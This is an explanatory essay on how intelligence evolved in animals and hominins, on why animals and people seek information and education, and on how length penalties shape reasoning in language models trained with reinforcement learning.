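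Crows and parrots have brains of about 5 to 20 grams, yet *Why birds are smart* (Güntürkün, Pusch and Rose, 2024) judges their abilities similar to those of chimpanzees, whose brains weigh about 400 grams. Birds also lack the layered cortex that many neuroscientists consider essential for complex cognition. According to Quanta Magazine's *Intelligence Evolved at Least Twice in Vertebrate Animals* (2025), the complex neural circuits of birds and mammals probably evolved separately.

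The last common ancestor of octopuses and vertebrates lived nearly 600 million years ago and probably had no brain, according to *Children of time*, a paper on the likelihood of intelligent life elsewhere. Yet one octopus species carries around the parts of a shelter for later use, and cuttlefish, which are related to octopuses, can pass up food in front of them to wait for better food.

The same paper counts at least eight separate origins of clever, social, tool-using animals within roughly the last 100 million years. They are the octopus and squid group, parrots, crows, elephants, whales and dolphins, apes, Old World monkeys, and New World monkeys. The three primate origins are not fully independent, because these groups inherited much of their brain structure from a common ancestor. Osvath and colleagues stress the difference between convergent evolution and parallel evolution, in which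 related lineages change in similar ways from a similar starting point. *A cerebellar substrate for cognition evolved multiple times independently in mammals* (Smaers, Turner and colleagues, 2018) describes a possible case of parallel evolution. Several mammal lineages separately changed the same inherited region at the sides of the cerebellum, and its relative size is correlated with general cognitive performance in primates.

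### Why the largest brains became larger

Fossils and comparisons between living species suggest that brains have grown in many vertebrate lineages. The common ancestor of whales and hippos had an estimated EQ of about 0.47, compared with 1.4 for the later ancestor of all living whales and between 4 and 5 for dolphins. An elephant relative that lived 35 million years ago had an EQ of about 0.2, roughly a tenth of a living elephant's. EQ predicts test scores poorly, but changes this large need an explanation.

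The largest brains could have grown over evolutionary time without general selection for larger brains. If many lineages start with tiny brains, and each is as likely to evolve a smaller brain as a larger one, the range of sizes can widen only upwards because brain size cannot fall below zero. The largest brains then get larger even though selection has no overall direction. *Children of time* favours a version of this explanation in which the number of lineages also grew, so that more of them reached extremes. On this view, the most intelligent animals result from increasing variety and do not show that intelligence is generally an advantage.

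This explanation does not fit primates well. In *Reconstructing the ups and downs of primate brain evolution*, Montgomery, Capellini and colleagues (2010) used data from 37 living and 23 extinct species to estimate the brain and body sizes of their ancestors. They compared a statistical model in which size was equally likely to rise or fall with one that had an overall trend. The model with a trend fitted better for both absolute and relative brain size, but not for body size. Chance and a general increase in body size therefore do not seem to fully explain why primate brains grew.

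Brain mass fell on only ten of the 70 branches in a family tree of living primates, including some that led to marmosets, lemurs and mangabeys. Body mass also fell on all ten, and relative brain size still rose in mouse lemurs, as in most of the island foxes. Relative brain size fell on only three branches, mostly because the body had grown faster than the brain. Growth was much more common than shrinkage, at least in primates. The method estimates only the net change along each branch, so it would miss a brain that shrank and then recovered.

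### How similar the separate origins are

Barton and Barrett (2025), in *Embodied cognitive evolution and the limits of convergence*, accept that distantly related animals have evolved similar behaviour but doubt that similar cognition underlies it. Researchers usually look for abilities such as planning and self-control, which are concepts from human psychology. Barton and Barrett point out that biologists have asked whether crows are "feathered apes", but never whether apes are wingless crows. Researchers also tend to treat differences in eyes and limbs as complications that a good test should remove, whereas Barton and Barrett argue that cognition cannot be separated from sensing and moving.

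The octopus is one of Barton and Barrett's main examples. Most of its neurons are in its arms, and an amputated arm continues to explore in complex ways. Octopuses and their relatives are also mostly solitary and short-lived, unlike most large-brained vertebrates. Barton and Barrett find little resemblance between octopuses and these vertebrates beyond a large, elaborate nervous system, though the octopus should be a good place to look for resemblance if similar conditions tend to produce similar minds.

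Bodies seem to affect cognition in primates too. Garcia-Pelegrin and colleagues performed sleight-of-hand tricks for three primate species and found that the animals' ability to predict the outcome was related to how well they could press their thumbs against their fingers. We would have no obvious reason to expect this if prediction were a general mental ability.

This criticism is more about what evolved than about whether it was useful. A crow that makes a hooked tool gets food it would otherwise miss, whether or not it thinks as an ape does. But the criticism does weaken the inference that, because many species are clever, they all gained a single general ability. Such an ability would be surprising anyway. Burkart and colleagues (2017), in *The evolution of general intelligence*, call it a major puzzle because evolution could readily add specialised abilities one at a time as animals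 needed them. Spatial memory in chickadees looks like one of these specialised abilities.

Barton and Barrett do see convergence in the link between brains and movement. Complex, centralised brains evolved separately in vertebrates and their relatives, in octopuses and their relatives, and in insects and other arthropods. These are also the lineages in which animals make rapid sequences of movements guided by their senses. Better cognition may therefore be useful mainly to animals that can act in many ways, in which case the tendency towards intelligence would depend on having a suitable body.

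Human-level cognition is much rarer than ape-like intelligence. *Intrinsic negative feedback as a limiting factor* reports that capuchin monkeys, elephants, whales and some birds have abilities very like those of apes, but that human intelligence appeared late and only once. Whatever favours intelligence in crows or apes does not usually lead to human intelligence.

### What human existence can and cannot tell us

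Humans are a biased sample for judging how likely intelligence is to evolve, because only a species intelligent enough to ask the question can observe the answer. This bias is called an observer selection effect.

The fact that intelligence evolved on Earth does little to show how often it evolves on planets with animal life. Intelligent observers might evolve on half of these planets or on one in a billion. If there are enough such planets, observers will exist in either case, and all of them will find that their own planet produced intelligence.

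Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom examined this problem in *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), which assesses the argument that engineers should be able to create human-level intelligence because evolution did so without foresight. If evolution succeeded only through extraordinary luck, its success gives that argument much less support. They explain that the strength of the selection effect depends on a disputed question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, people should favour hypotheses on which more observers exist, so human existence would count in favour of intelligence being easy to evolve.

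The repeated evolution of intelligence outside the human line avoids part of the problem. Humans could have evolved and asked the question on a planet without clever crows or octopuses, so human existence does not guarantee theirs. Their abilities are therefore better evidence that intelligence of that kind is fairly easy to evolve once animals exist.

This evidence is limited because crows, octopuses and humans share the early steps that produced animals with nerve cells, and those steps might have been very unlikely. All three also evolved on Earth, which may be unusually favourable to complex life. No living lineage except ours has gone from an ape's intelligence to a human's, so we can't learn from crows or octopuses how likely that last step is.

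The selection effect also makes the rarity of human-level intelligence weaker evidence against a general tendency toward greater intelligence than it seems. The first species to ask whether intelligence is common will find no equals on its planet, even if others would have reached the same level a few million years later.

### Rivalry as a driver of brain growth

Montgomery and colleagues' estimates imply that the common ancestor of humans and chimpanzees had a brain of about 340 grams, a quarter of the 1,330 grams they give for humans. In one family of explanations, hominins (humans and their extinct relatives since the split from chimpanzees) needed larger brains mainly to deal with one another.

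In the arms-race version, an individual does well by outwitting others in its group. As monkeys evolve to be cleverer, nuts get no harder to crack but rivals get harder to deceive, so each improvement raises the standard that others have to meet. In the break-even rule, ΔB need not fall as average ability rises, because the benefit depends on being cleverer than one's rivals. The group may gain nothing, since every member has to feed a larger brain while its rank stays the same.

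Muthukrishna, Doebeli and colleagues (2018), in *The Cultural Brain Hypothesis*, point out that researchers have placed several different mechanisms under this heading. Some models involve an arms race between cooperation and deception. In another, by Gavrilets and Vose, males compete for females, and males with larger brains can learn more effective strategies. Other models involve coordination in large groups or cooperation against rival groups, where cognition is an advantage even if individuals don't have to outwit their neighbours.

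The main evidence for the social accounts is that primates with larger brains tend to live in larger groups, but this relationship does not hold in other kinds of animal. It also has exceptions among primates. Montgomery and colleagues estimated that relative brain size rose most on the branches leading to tarsiers and to the aye-aye, a lemur from Madagascar. Neither is more sociable than its close relatives, and the aye-aye's large brain is partly due to its specialised sense of smell. Rivalry may have contributed to hominin brain growth, but it cannot be the only reason primate brains grew.

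### Feedback between culture and brain size

Muthukrishna and colleagues propose that brains grew because they store useful knowledge, which an animal can work out for itself or learn from others. If animals learn from one another reliably, knowledge can build up over generations. More knowledge makes a larger brain more useful, and larger brains can then hold that knowledge and add to it.

They tested this idea in a computer simulation of 50 groups, each starting with ten individuals, over 200,000 generations. Every individual has a brain of size b and an amount of useful knowledge a, which cannot exceed b. Its chance of dying before it reproduces is

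d = (b² / 10,000) × e^(−λa/b)

where λ is how much knowledge improves survival in that environment. An individual with a brain of size 50 and no knowledge has a 25% chance of dying. If λ is 1 and its brain is full, the chance falls to about 9%. Doubling the size of an empty brain makes death four times as likely. Knowledge also lets a group support more members and, in most runs, gives an individual a larger share of the births.

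In most simulation runs, individuals kept learning mainly on their own. A human-like take-off, in which large brains held knowledge that no individual could realistically have worked out alone, occurred only in a narrow range of conditions. Learners had to copy others very accurately. Copying had to be nearly perfect if all individuals initially learned on their own, but an accuracy above about 85% was enough if social learning was already widespread. The environment also had to reward knowledge well, and breeding could not be dominated by a few individuals. The ancestors had to be good enough at solving problems to create knowledge worth copying, but not so good that copying was pointless.

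These narrow conditions could explain why many animals learn from one another but only humans have built up culture on this scale. The simulation also reproduced the link between brain size and group size in primates, and predicted a weaker link in animals that rely less on social learning. The primate link was already known, however, so matching it is a weaker test than predicting something new. The researchers also assumed that larger brains hold more knowledge and that knowledge improves survival and reproduction, so the simulation cannot establish that either was true of hominins.

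The feedback can also run in reverse. The model predicts that brains would shrink if copying became less accurate or knowledge became harder to obtain, because a larger brain uses more energy and benefits an individual only if there is enough they can learn.

### González-Forero's models

The evolutionary biologist Mauricio González-Forero has approached the same question by modelling how the body uses energy. *A model for brain life history evolution* (González-Forero, Faulwasser and Lehmann, 2017) divides a female's body into brain, reproductive tissue and everything else. She uses skills to get energy from her environment, and natural selection determines how much of that energy goes to growing each part at each age. In this first version of the model, she faces only ecological problems, such as finding food or making it edible, and solves them alone or with her mother's help.

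Skills need energy too. Let x be her level of skill, M the energy her brain uses per day and s the share of it that goes to skills. Let m be the daily energy needed to remember one unit of skill and L the energy needed to learn one. Skill then grows at the rate

dx/dt = (sM − mx) / L

She stops gaining skills when remembering the ones she has takes all the energy available for skills, at x = sM/m. If 100 units of energy a day go to skills and each skill takes 2 units a day to remember, she can keep 50 skills. With an adult brain that uses twice as much energy, she could keep 100.

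With values taken from modern humans, the model produced a childhood, an adolescence, and adults with brains and bodies about the size of those of ancient humans. Large brains evolved in the model when the environment was moderately challenging, skills were moderately effective and memory needed a lot of energy. The last condition matters because a female whose memories take more energy to maintain needs a larger brain to keep the same skills. The results suggest that ecological problems alone could have produced large brains, but they do not show that this happened, especially since the model relied on human data.

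In 2018 González-Forero and Andy Gardner added social problems to the model. According to Muthukrishna and colleagues, the best match to humans came from a mix of 60% ecological problems, 30% cooperative ones and 10% competition between groups, with little competition between individuals. This counts against the arms-race account, at least in its simplest form. In the model, cooperation tended to reduce brain size, because individuals could rely on their partners' skills. Relying on nestmates may similarly reduce brain size in breeding ants.

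González-Forero's 2024 model followed brain size over evolutionary time and recovered the brain and body sizes of seven hominin species. It also suggested that brains may have grown without any direct selection for larger ones. Selection on one trait can change another if the same genetic differences affect both:

change in brain size = V × S₁ + C × S₂

V is the inherited variation in brain size, and S₁ is the direct selection on it. C is the genetic association between brain size and a second trait, and S₂ is the selection on that trait. Even if S₁ is zero, brains can grow through the second term. In the model, the second trait was the number of mature ovarian follicles (the structures that release eggs) later in development. The association arose when females faced a challenging environment and apparently also had cumulative culture.

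Large brains were still useful, because skills brought in the energy for reproduction. The lack of direct selection is partly a result of the model's design, in which brain size affects reproduction only through energy and growth. The finding comes from a simulation, and nobody has measured this genetic association in extinct hominins. But it shows that brain size can increase over a long period without selection favoring each increase for its own sake.

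### Yudkowsky's inference from hominin evolution

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky used hominin evolution as evidence about how much an AI would gain by using its intelligence to become more intelligent. If each improvement were much less useful than the last, the process would soon slow down.

Yudkowsky argued that hominin evolution shows no sign that the benefits of cognition fell off sharply beyond the level of a chimpanzee. If they had, they would soon have stopped justifying the extra energy that larger brains use, and hominin brains should have stopped growing early. Hominin brains kept growing for millions of years and reached about four times the ancestral size, so the returns to cognition apparently remained high.

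Under the break-even rule, continued growth suggests that ΔB stayed above ΔC, but not that ΔB stayed high, because ΔC may have fallen. Suppose that ΔB was 10, 7 and 4 units of fitness for three successive enlargements of the brain. If ΔC was 8 each time, only the first enlargement would have been worthwhile. If a richer diet reduced ΔC to 6 for the second and 3 for the third, all three would have been worthwhile, even though ΔB fell by 60%. Hominins did gain energy from meat and other rich foods, so their brains could have continued to grow despite sharply diminishing returns.

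Culture could also have masked diminishing returns to larger brains. As shared knowledge grew, each increase in brain size gave hominins access to more of it. The benefit came from brain and culture together, so a larger brain might have been worth very little to a hominin with nobody to learn from. Hands probably mattered as well, because they let hominins turn ideas into tools. Yudkowsky's inference could still hold for an AI that already has plentiful energy, knowledge and means of action, but hominin evolution does not show what intelligence would have been worth without them.

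The end of this growth is just as hard to interpret. Human brains shrank by about 10% during the late Pleistocene, as bodies also became smaller. Muthukrishna and colleagues note that larger brains make birth more difficult. Growth may have stopped because further intelligence was no longer useful, or because mothers could not safely give birth to children with larger heads, a limit that machines would not face.

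Rapid brain growth is not enough to produce the returns that humans got from it. According to *Children of time*, relative brain size grew faster in some dolphin lineages over the last ten million years than it did in hominins. Dolphins became clever, social animals, but they have no hands and did not develop a technological civilisation. Montgomery and colleagues found that relative brain size also grew faster on three branches of the monkey family tree than on the human branch.

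Hominins are also only one lineage, and people study them closely because they became so intelligent. Any species able to ask whether greater intelligence continued to be beneficial would probably find that it had for its own ancestors, even if it had stopped being beneficial in almost every other lineage.

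## Animals and people that invest in their own knowledge

Hominin brains grew through selection, not because any hominin chose a larger brain, so their growth doesn't show whether individuals seek greater intelligence. Evidence of seeking has to come from what individuals do to improve their own decisions. Many animals look around or watch others before they act, some give up food for information they cannot use, and people spend years at school.

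### What a piece of information is worth

The value of information is the expected gain from deciding with a piece of information rather than without it:

V = Σ P(e) × max EU(a | e) − max EU(a)

Here e is a possible result of looking, and P(e) is its probability. EU(a) is the expected payoff of action a given what the agent knows now, and EU(a | e) is its expected payoff after the agent sees e. "Max" means the agent takes the best action available.

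Suppose food worth 10 units is at site A with probability 0.6 or at site B with probability 0.4, and an animal has time to visit only one of them. Its best guess is A, which yields 6 units on average. If it knew where the food was, it would always get 10, so knowing is worth 10 − 6 = 4 units. A search that uses up more than 4 units is not worth making. In the break-even rule, ΔB is the value of the information and ΔC is the amount the search uses up.

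The value depends on what the animal already knows. If the chance of food at A were 0.95, knowing for certain would be worth only 0.5. A clue that could move the chance at A from 0.6 only to 0.55 or 0.65 would be worth nothing, because the animal would go to A either way.

In 1967 the statistician I. J. Good proved that free information never has a negative value for an ideal agent. The agent can always ignore what it learns and do what it would have done anyway. Its best action after each possible result is therefore at least as good as its original choice, so choosing after learning the result is at least as good on average. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell 2024) describes two forerunners of the proof, an unpublished note by Frank Ramsey and a 1931 paper by Hosiasson.

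The proof needs strong assumptions, and the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, considers its conclusion plainly false as a claim about all decisions. Bostrom mentions two idealisations in such models, that knowledge has no value for its own sake and that other agents cannot see what the agent knows. Looking also usually takes time or effort. The formula still predicts that an animal searching for food will look more often when it does not know where the food is and when the food is better, and less often when looking is hard.

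### Looking before choosing

Josep Call and Malinda Carpenter published a simple test in 2001 of whether animals and young children seek information they lack. An experimenter hides food in one of several tubes, and the animal gets only what is in the tube it chooses first. Before choosing, it can bend down and look inside. Sometimes it has watched the experimenter hide the food, and sometimes a screen has blocked its view. Chimpanzees, orangutans and young children looked more often when they had not seen the experimenter hide the food.

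In *Do apes know that they could be wrong?*, Call (2010) varied the conditions for 26 apes of four species, and the results all fit the formula. When the tubes lay at an angle, so that looking took more effort, the apes looked 41% less if they had seen the food go in but only 12% less if they had not. After a delay of up to two minutes, they remembered the right tube less well and checked more often. They also checked more often for a grape than for a piece of orange or carrot, although they remembered the locations equally well.

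Wild monkeys fit this pattern less closely. Subias, Katsu and Yamada (2024), in *Metacognition in wild Japanese macaques*, tested ten free-ranging macaques on the Japanese island of Awajishima. The monkeys rarely looked inside before choosing when there were only two tubes, so the researchers used four. Looking is more useful with four tubes because a guess is right only a quarter of the time, rather than half.

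In some trials the experimenter put her fingers into every tube, so the monkeys could not tell where she had left the food. They found it 82% of the time if they looked and 25% of the time if they did not, a difference of 57 percentage points. When they had seen which tube she used, they were right 99% of the time without looking, so looking could help very little. They looked in 82% of the uncertain trials but also in 44% of the obvious ones. When the researchers lowered the tubes to make looking harder, the monkeys looked less in both kinds of trial. Better food made no difference to the group as a whole.

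Call compares unnecessary looks to a traveller checking for a passport that is almost certainly in the bag. The check takes a moment, and a mistake would be serious. This comparison explains the apes' behaviour better than the macaques', because the macaques did not check more when they had more to lose.

Researchers disagree about whether these animals know that they lack knowledge. An animal might search whenever it feels no strong urge to reach for a particular tube. Call's results with apes count against this explanation, because better food should have strengthened the urge to reach and so reduced looking. The dispute matters because an animal that recognises its own ignorance and acts to correct it comes closer to pursuing knowledge as a means to other goals.

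Most of these animals needed the information within seconds. Some do less well when the information would be useful only later. *Do Capuchin Monkeys (Cebus apella) Diagnose Causal Relations* describes monkeys that could place objects on a machine to find out which ones activated it. They tested objects when food followed at once but stopped when it did not, even though a test would have helped them in the next trial. Scrub-jays look further ahead. *Rats did not show evidence of prospective information-seeking* reports that the jays spent longer studying where food was hidden before a problem with four possible hiding places than before one with only one. The rats in the paper's pilot study showed no such foresight.

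### Paying for useless news

Several species give up food for information that cannot help them get more, so they do not seek information only as a means to food.

In *Irrational choice and the value of information*, Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015) gave starlings a choice between two keys. One led to food 20% of the time, and a coloured light showed at once whether food was coming. The other led to food 50% of the time, but its lights didn't show whether food was coming. Either way, the bird had to wait ten seconds and could not change the outcome. After training, the starlings chose the informative key 99.9% of the time, and so lost 60% of the food they could have had. They still preferred that key when it led to food only 10% of the time.

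The starlings understood what the lights meant. When they could choose between the lights, they preferred the one that guaranteed food to the uninformative ones, and the uninformative ones to the one that ruled food out. In another version of the experiment, the informative light came on only at the end of the ten seconds, and the starlings almost never chose the key that led to it.

Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by how hunting works in nature, where a predator gives up a chase once the prey is sure to escape. Suppose a successful chase lasts ten seconds. A predator that catches its prey 20% of the time, but can tell at once when the prey will escape, abandons four chases in five immediately and spends about ten seconds chasing per catch. With prey that it catches half the time but whose escape becomes clear only at the end, it spends 20 seconds per catch. The first, more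 informative prey is the better choice if search time between chases is ignored, and the researchers argue that animals do ignore it when they learn the value of each option. A bird in the laboratory cannot cut a losing trial short, so a rule that works well in the wild loses it food.

Monkeys and people also give up some of a reward to learn the result of a gamble early. According to the University of Rochester, rhesus macaques chose a gamble that revealed its result immediately even when the winnings were up to 25% smaller. In *A neural mechanism for conserved value computations integrating information and rewards* (2024), Bromberg-Martin, Feng and colleagues gave 565 people and four monkeys similar choices between lotteries. On average, people would give up about 17% of the expected reward to learn the result early, and one monkey would give up 16%. In *Intrinsic Valuation of Information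 in Decision Making under Uncertainty*, people gave up only about 3% of their available winnings, so the share people will give up varies greatly with the task.

A misapplied hunting rule is only one possible explanation. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review evidence that reducing uncertainty is rewarding in itself, at least for humans and macaques. Some animals may instead be attracted to the signal for good news. Pigeons, for example, do not seem interested in signals that clearly indicate only bad outcomes. Goldfish showed no preference for early information, and rats stopped preferring it when they had to give up a great deal to get it.

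On any of these accounts, an animal can seek information without working out that it will help. This makes it harder to infer motive from behaviour, because a monkey that looks into a tube may want the food or may just like finding out. The results still offer some support for Goal Realization, since a general preference for information would be a disadvantage unless information was usually useful to the animals that had it. The results offer less support for Goal Pursuit by reasoning about means and ends. They also show that a preference for information can lead an animal to give up much more than it gains.

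### Copying instead of finding out

An animal can often avoid the effort of finding something out by copying one that already knows. In the earlier example with a payoff of 10, an animal that used 3 units to learn for itself got 6 on average. An animal that copied without effort and was right 80% of the time would get 8 on average, even though it would make more mistakes.

In a 1988 model by the anthropologist Alan Rogers, animals that copy others do better than those that learn for themselves as long as copiers are rare. As copiers become common, fewer animals check whether the world has changed, so copied choices are more often out of date. The two strategies end up doing equally well, and the population is no better off than if every animal had learned for itself.

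Experiments on sticklebacks, which are small fish, show when animals copy others. In 2003 Isabelle Coolen and colleagues let sticklebacks watch other fish feeding at a rich patch and a poor one. Nine-spined sticklebacks later went to the rich patch, but three-spined sticklebacks did not use what they had seen. Three-spined sticklebacks have larger spines and more body armour, so exploring is probably less dangerous for them. The next year, Yfke van Bergen, Coolen and Kevin Laland gave nine-spined sticklebacks experience that conflicted with what other fish were doing. The sticklebacks relied on their own experience if it was recent and consistent, and copied the others if it was unreliable or a week old.

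Copying therefore reduces the benefit of learning for oneself, much as expert advice does in Bostrom's exception. Among hominins, however, shared knowledge may have increased the benefit of cognition by making larger brains more useful.

### Deliberate enhancement in humans

Looking into a tube or copying a neighbour can improve a particular decision, but it does not make an animal better at learning or reasoning. Animals cannot choose a larger brain, and there is no good evidence that any of them practises a skill to think better. Humans knowingly try to improve their thinking, so they are the only test so far of whether living agents deliberately seek greater intelligence.

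Schooling is the largest investment of this kind, and it improves cognitive ability. Clever children tend to stay at school longer, so a simple comparison would exaggerate the effect. In 2018 Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob combined studies that accounted for this, for example by comparing people before and after a change in the school-leaving age. The studies covered more than 600,000 people, and each extra year of education raised intelligence test scores by about one to five points.

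Schooling also raises earnings. Indonesia built more than 61,000 primary schools in the 1970s. Esther Duflo compared children young enough to attend them with those slightly too old, in districts that received many new schools and districts that received few. She estimated in 2001 that each additional year of schooling increased wages by about 7% to 11%.

Higher education is better evidence than school attendance that people seek these benefits, because it is mostly voluntary, while laws and parents make children go to school. UNESCO, the United Nations education agency, put the worldwide enrolment ratio in higher education at about 40% in 2020, roughly double the figure for 2000.

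People also improve their thinking with tools. Most of the earliest known writing, from Mesopotamia, consists of administrative records such as lists of grain and rations. A clay tablet let an official keep track of more than anyone could remember, with no change to the brain. Drugs have been less successful. In 2017 Andreas Franke and colleagues gave 39 chess players modafinil, methylphenidate, caffeine or a placebo before timed games against a computer. All three drugs made the players think for longer, so they lost more games by running out of time, and their overall results did not improve. When the researchers left out the games lost on time, players did better on modafinil and methylphenidate than on the placebo.

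The break-even rule also helps explain why people leave education. Suppose someone earns 30,000 a year and another year of full-time study would raise that by 9%, or 2,700. Ignoring fees, tax and interest, it would take just over 11 years to recover the lost earnings. The extra year would pay off for a 20-year-old with 45 working years ahead but not for a 58-year-old with seven. The economist Yoram Ben-Porath used similar reasoning in 1967 to explain why people do most of their studying when young. As they become more skilled, an hour of study also costs them more in lost pay.

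An experiment in the Dominican Republic helps to separate studying as a means to higher earnings from studying out of curiosity, for status or to please one's parents. In a study published in 2010, Robert Jensen found that boys in the last year of primary school greatly underestimated how much finishing secondary school would raise their earnings. At randomly chosen schools, researchers told students the measured difference. Over the next four years, these students completed on average 0.20 to 0.35 more years of school than those who had not been told. Curiosity or parental pressure would not explain this, since only the information about earnings varied between the groups. The students from the poorest households hardly changed their behaviour, probably because their families could not afford to keep them at school.

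## Language models trained with and without a price on reasoning

People give up earnings to study for longer, and a language model's reasoning also has an expense, which researchers can count. A language model is an AI system that writes text piece by piece. Before it answers a question, it can write out its working, trying a method, checking the result and starting again if something looks wrong. The units of text in this working are called reasoning tokens, and each is usually a short word or part of a longer one. Every token takes computing time, so longer reasoning costs more money.

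Developers can train a model with and without a penalty for length and compare how much reasoning develops. Biologists cannot make the same comparison in animals, because brain tissue always needs energy.

### Training on problems with checkable answers

Reinforcement learning is training that makes a system more likely to repeat behaviour that earned reward. It works especially well on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and programming. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1-Zero, which it had trained this way from an ordinary language model. The reward came from simple rules, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, later updated). A program compared the model's final answer with the correct one or ran the model's code, and checked that the response followed a set format.

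In each round of training, the model writes several answers to the same problem and the program gives each one a reward. The training method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), then compares each reward with the others in the group:

A = (r − μ) / σ

Here r is the answer's reward, μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards, and A is called the advantage. If two of eight answers are right, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the right answers have an advantage of about 1.7 and the wrong ones about −0.6. The method then makes the model more likely to produce the tokens in answers with a positive advantage and less likely to produce those in answers with a negative advantage, before the next round begins.

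Nobody grades the reasoning itself. The robotics researcher Kyle Vedder calls the process "outcome-based natural selection" and reports that most training computation now goes into it (Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*). Like selection in the fruit flies, it needs variation. If every answer in the group is wrong, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

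Early in training, much of the improvement may come from making existing successes more frequent. *Steepest Paths First* (2026) reports that 100 steps of reinforcement learning mainly raised a model's chance of success within a few attempts, while the share of problems it could solve at least once in many attempts stayed flat. For example, a model that solves a problem in 30% of attempts will almost certainly solve it at least once in 32, so raising its success rate to 60% helps a great deal on a single attempt but hardly at all over 32. However, 100 steps is a short run and does not show what longer training can add.

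### A price on length

A developer who wants shorter reasoning can subtract a charge for it:

score = accuracy − λ × length

The price λ (the Greek letter lambda) is the amount of accuracy that the developer would give up to save a thousand tokens. In an invented example, a model answers 60% of problems correctly with 1,000 tokens of reasoning, 72% with 2,000, 76% with 4,000 and 77% with 8,000. Its average scores at three prices are:

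| Reasoning length | λ = 0 | λ = 0.01 | λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 tokens | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.55 |
| 2,000 tokens | 0.72 | 0.70 | **0.62** |
| 4,000 tokens | 0.76 | **0.72** | 0.56 |
| 8,000 tokens | **0.77** | 0.69 | 0.37 |

The best length is 8,000 tokens with no penalty on reasoning, 4,000 with the low penalty and 2,000 with the high one. The break-even rule gives the same result. Going from 4,000 to 8,000 tokens adds one percentage point of accuracy, or 0.0025 per thousand extra tokens, so it is worthwhile only if λ is below 0.0025. Going from 2,000 to 4,000 adds 0.02 per thousand, which is enough to justify the longer reasoning under the low penalty but not the high one.

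Real models also show diminishing returns. On AIME, a mathematics competition that developers use as a test, giving a model 100 times as much computation for its answers has typically raised its score from about 20% to about 80%. Each tenfold increase adds roughly 30 percentage points, so the second 30 points take about ten times as much extra computation as the first.

### Why DeepSeek's answers became longer

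R1-Zero's reward did not penalize length. During training, its answers grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands, and its score on the 2024 AIME problems rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. *DeepSeek-R1 Thoughtology* (2025) describes how the model began to reconsider what it had written, often after words such as "wait" or "alternatively". Its reasoning was hard to read and mixed languages, so DeepSeek added examples of conversational reasoning and further rounds of training for the finished model, R1 (*DeepSeek-R1*, 2025).

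This looks like the λ = 0 column of the table, with length growing because longer reasoning produced more right answers, but some of the growth may have had nothing to do with accuracy. Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, pointed out that GRPO divides an answer's advantage by its number of tokens. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, one of 1,000 tokens receives a penalty of 0.001 per token, while one of 4,000 tokens receives only 0.00025. Because long wrong answers are penalised less per token, the model drifts towards writing more of them. For right answers the bias favours short ones, so the pressure towards length should be strongest on hard problems, where most answers are wrong.

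*RL in Name Only?* (2025) found evidence for this mechanism using a simpler training method with a similar bias. A model that learned from both its right and wrong answers wrote longer responses than one that learned only from its right answers. Liu and colleagues also tried a corrected formula, which *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes as a standard repair. It removes the division by length. It also removes the division by σ, which gives too much weight to very easy and very hard problems. With the correction, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy stayed about as high. Liu and colleagues found the same length bias in several popular open-source versions of an older training method, so the bias was not unique to DeepSeek.

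Accuracy can also change independently of response length. *R1-Zero's "Aha Moment" in Visual Reasoning on a 2B Non-SFT Model* (2025) describes attempts to reproduce DeepSeek's result in small models that answer questions about images. When the researchers started from models that already followed instructions, responses became shorter while accuracy improved. When they then rewarded length directly, responses became substantially longer, but accuracy stayed about the same.

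R1-Zero's longer answers therefore do not show on their own that the extra reasoning was useful, because a training formula can lengthen reasoning even when the added length brings no benefit. The model probably did gain from checking its work, since its scores rose so much.

### Experiments with length penalties

In 2025 Daman Arora and Andrea Zanette trained two reasoning models with a reward that was smaller when a correct answer was longer. They changed a single number, which works much like λ, to produce a range of models that reasoned at different lengths. The models used far less computation and kept most of their accuracy, which is what the example would predict if the original models were on the flat part of the curve.

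Pranjal Aggarwal and Sean Welleck trained a model, L1, to meet a target length instead of simply penalizing longer reasoning. Each prompt asked for a certain number of tokens, and the reward fell as the response's length moved away from that number in either direction. L1 could then reason briefly or at length on request, and its accuracy rose by roughly the same amount each time the length doubled.

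Including a length term in the reward does not always reduce accuracy. *RPO* (2026) tested a method that speeds up training by having models generate only part of each answer. With a reward that took length into account, models with 1.5 billion and 7 billion parameters scored higher than models trained with two standard methods. Without that reward, their accuracy could fall. The comparison with the standard methods tested partial generation and the length term together, so the improvement cannot be credited to the length term alone.

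A length penalty can also teach a model to give up quickly on problems it cannot yet solve. *EFRame* (2025) warns that when all the answers in a group are right, or all are wrong, length alone determines which of them the training favours. For example, if the penalty λ is 0.01 per thousand tokens, two wrong answers of 3,000 and 5,000 tokens receive rewards of −0.03 and −0.05. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation turns these into advantages of +1 and −1, the same as a right and a wrong answer would have without the penalty. Arora and Zanette avoided this by applying the penalty only to right answers.

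While developing Kimi k1.5, released in January 2025, the Chinese company Moonshot found that a length penalty could slow the early stages of training, so it trained without the penalty at first and added it later. One plausible reason is that long reasoning brings little benefit until a model has learned to use it well, so an early penalty discourages the practice the model needs. Fristoe and Botero's medium-brained birds face a similar problem.

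### When longer reasoning makes answers worse

On some tasks, more reasoning makes models less accurate even when it is not penalized, unlike in the example, where it always helped at least a little. In 2025 Aryo Pradipta Gema and colleagues published tests in which several leading models became less accurate as they reasoned for longer. One test asked how many fruits a person with an apple and an orange has, but added irrelevant details, such as the probability that the apple was of a certain variety. With more reasoning, Anthropic's Claude models were more likely to be distracted by these details. OpenAI's models resisted the distractions better, but tended to apply a familiar solution when a question merely resembled a well-known problem.

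In another test, models predicted students' grades from their habits. Hours of study were the best predictor, but when some models reasoned for longer, they gave more weight to plausible, less informative factors such as sleep. Showing them a few worked examples largely corrected this. The researchers designed the tests to expose such failures, and the models are now old, so the results do not show how common the problem is today.

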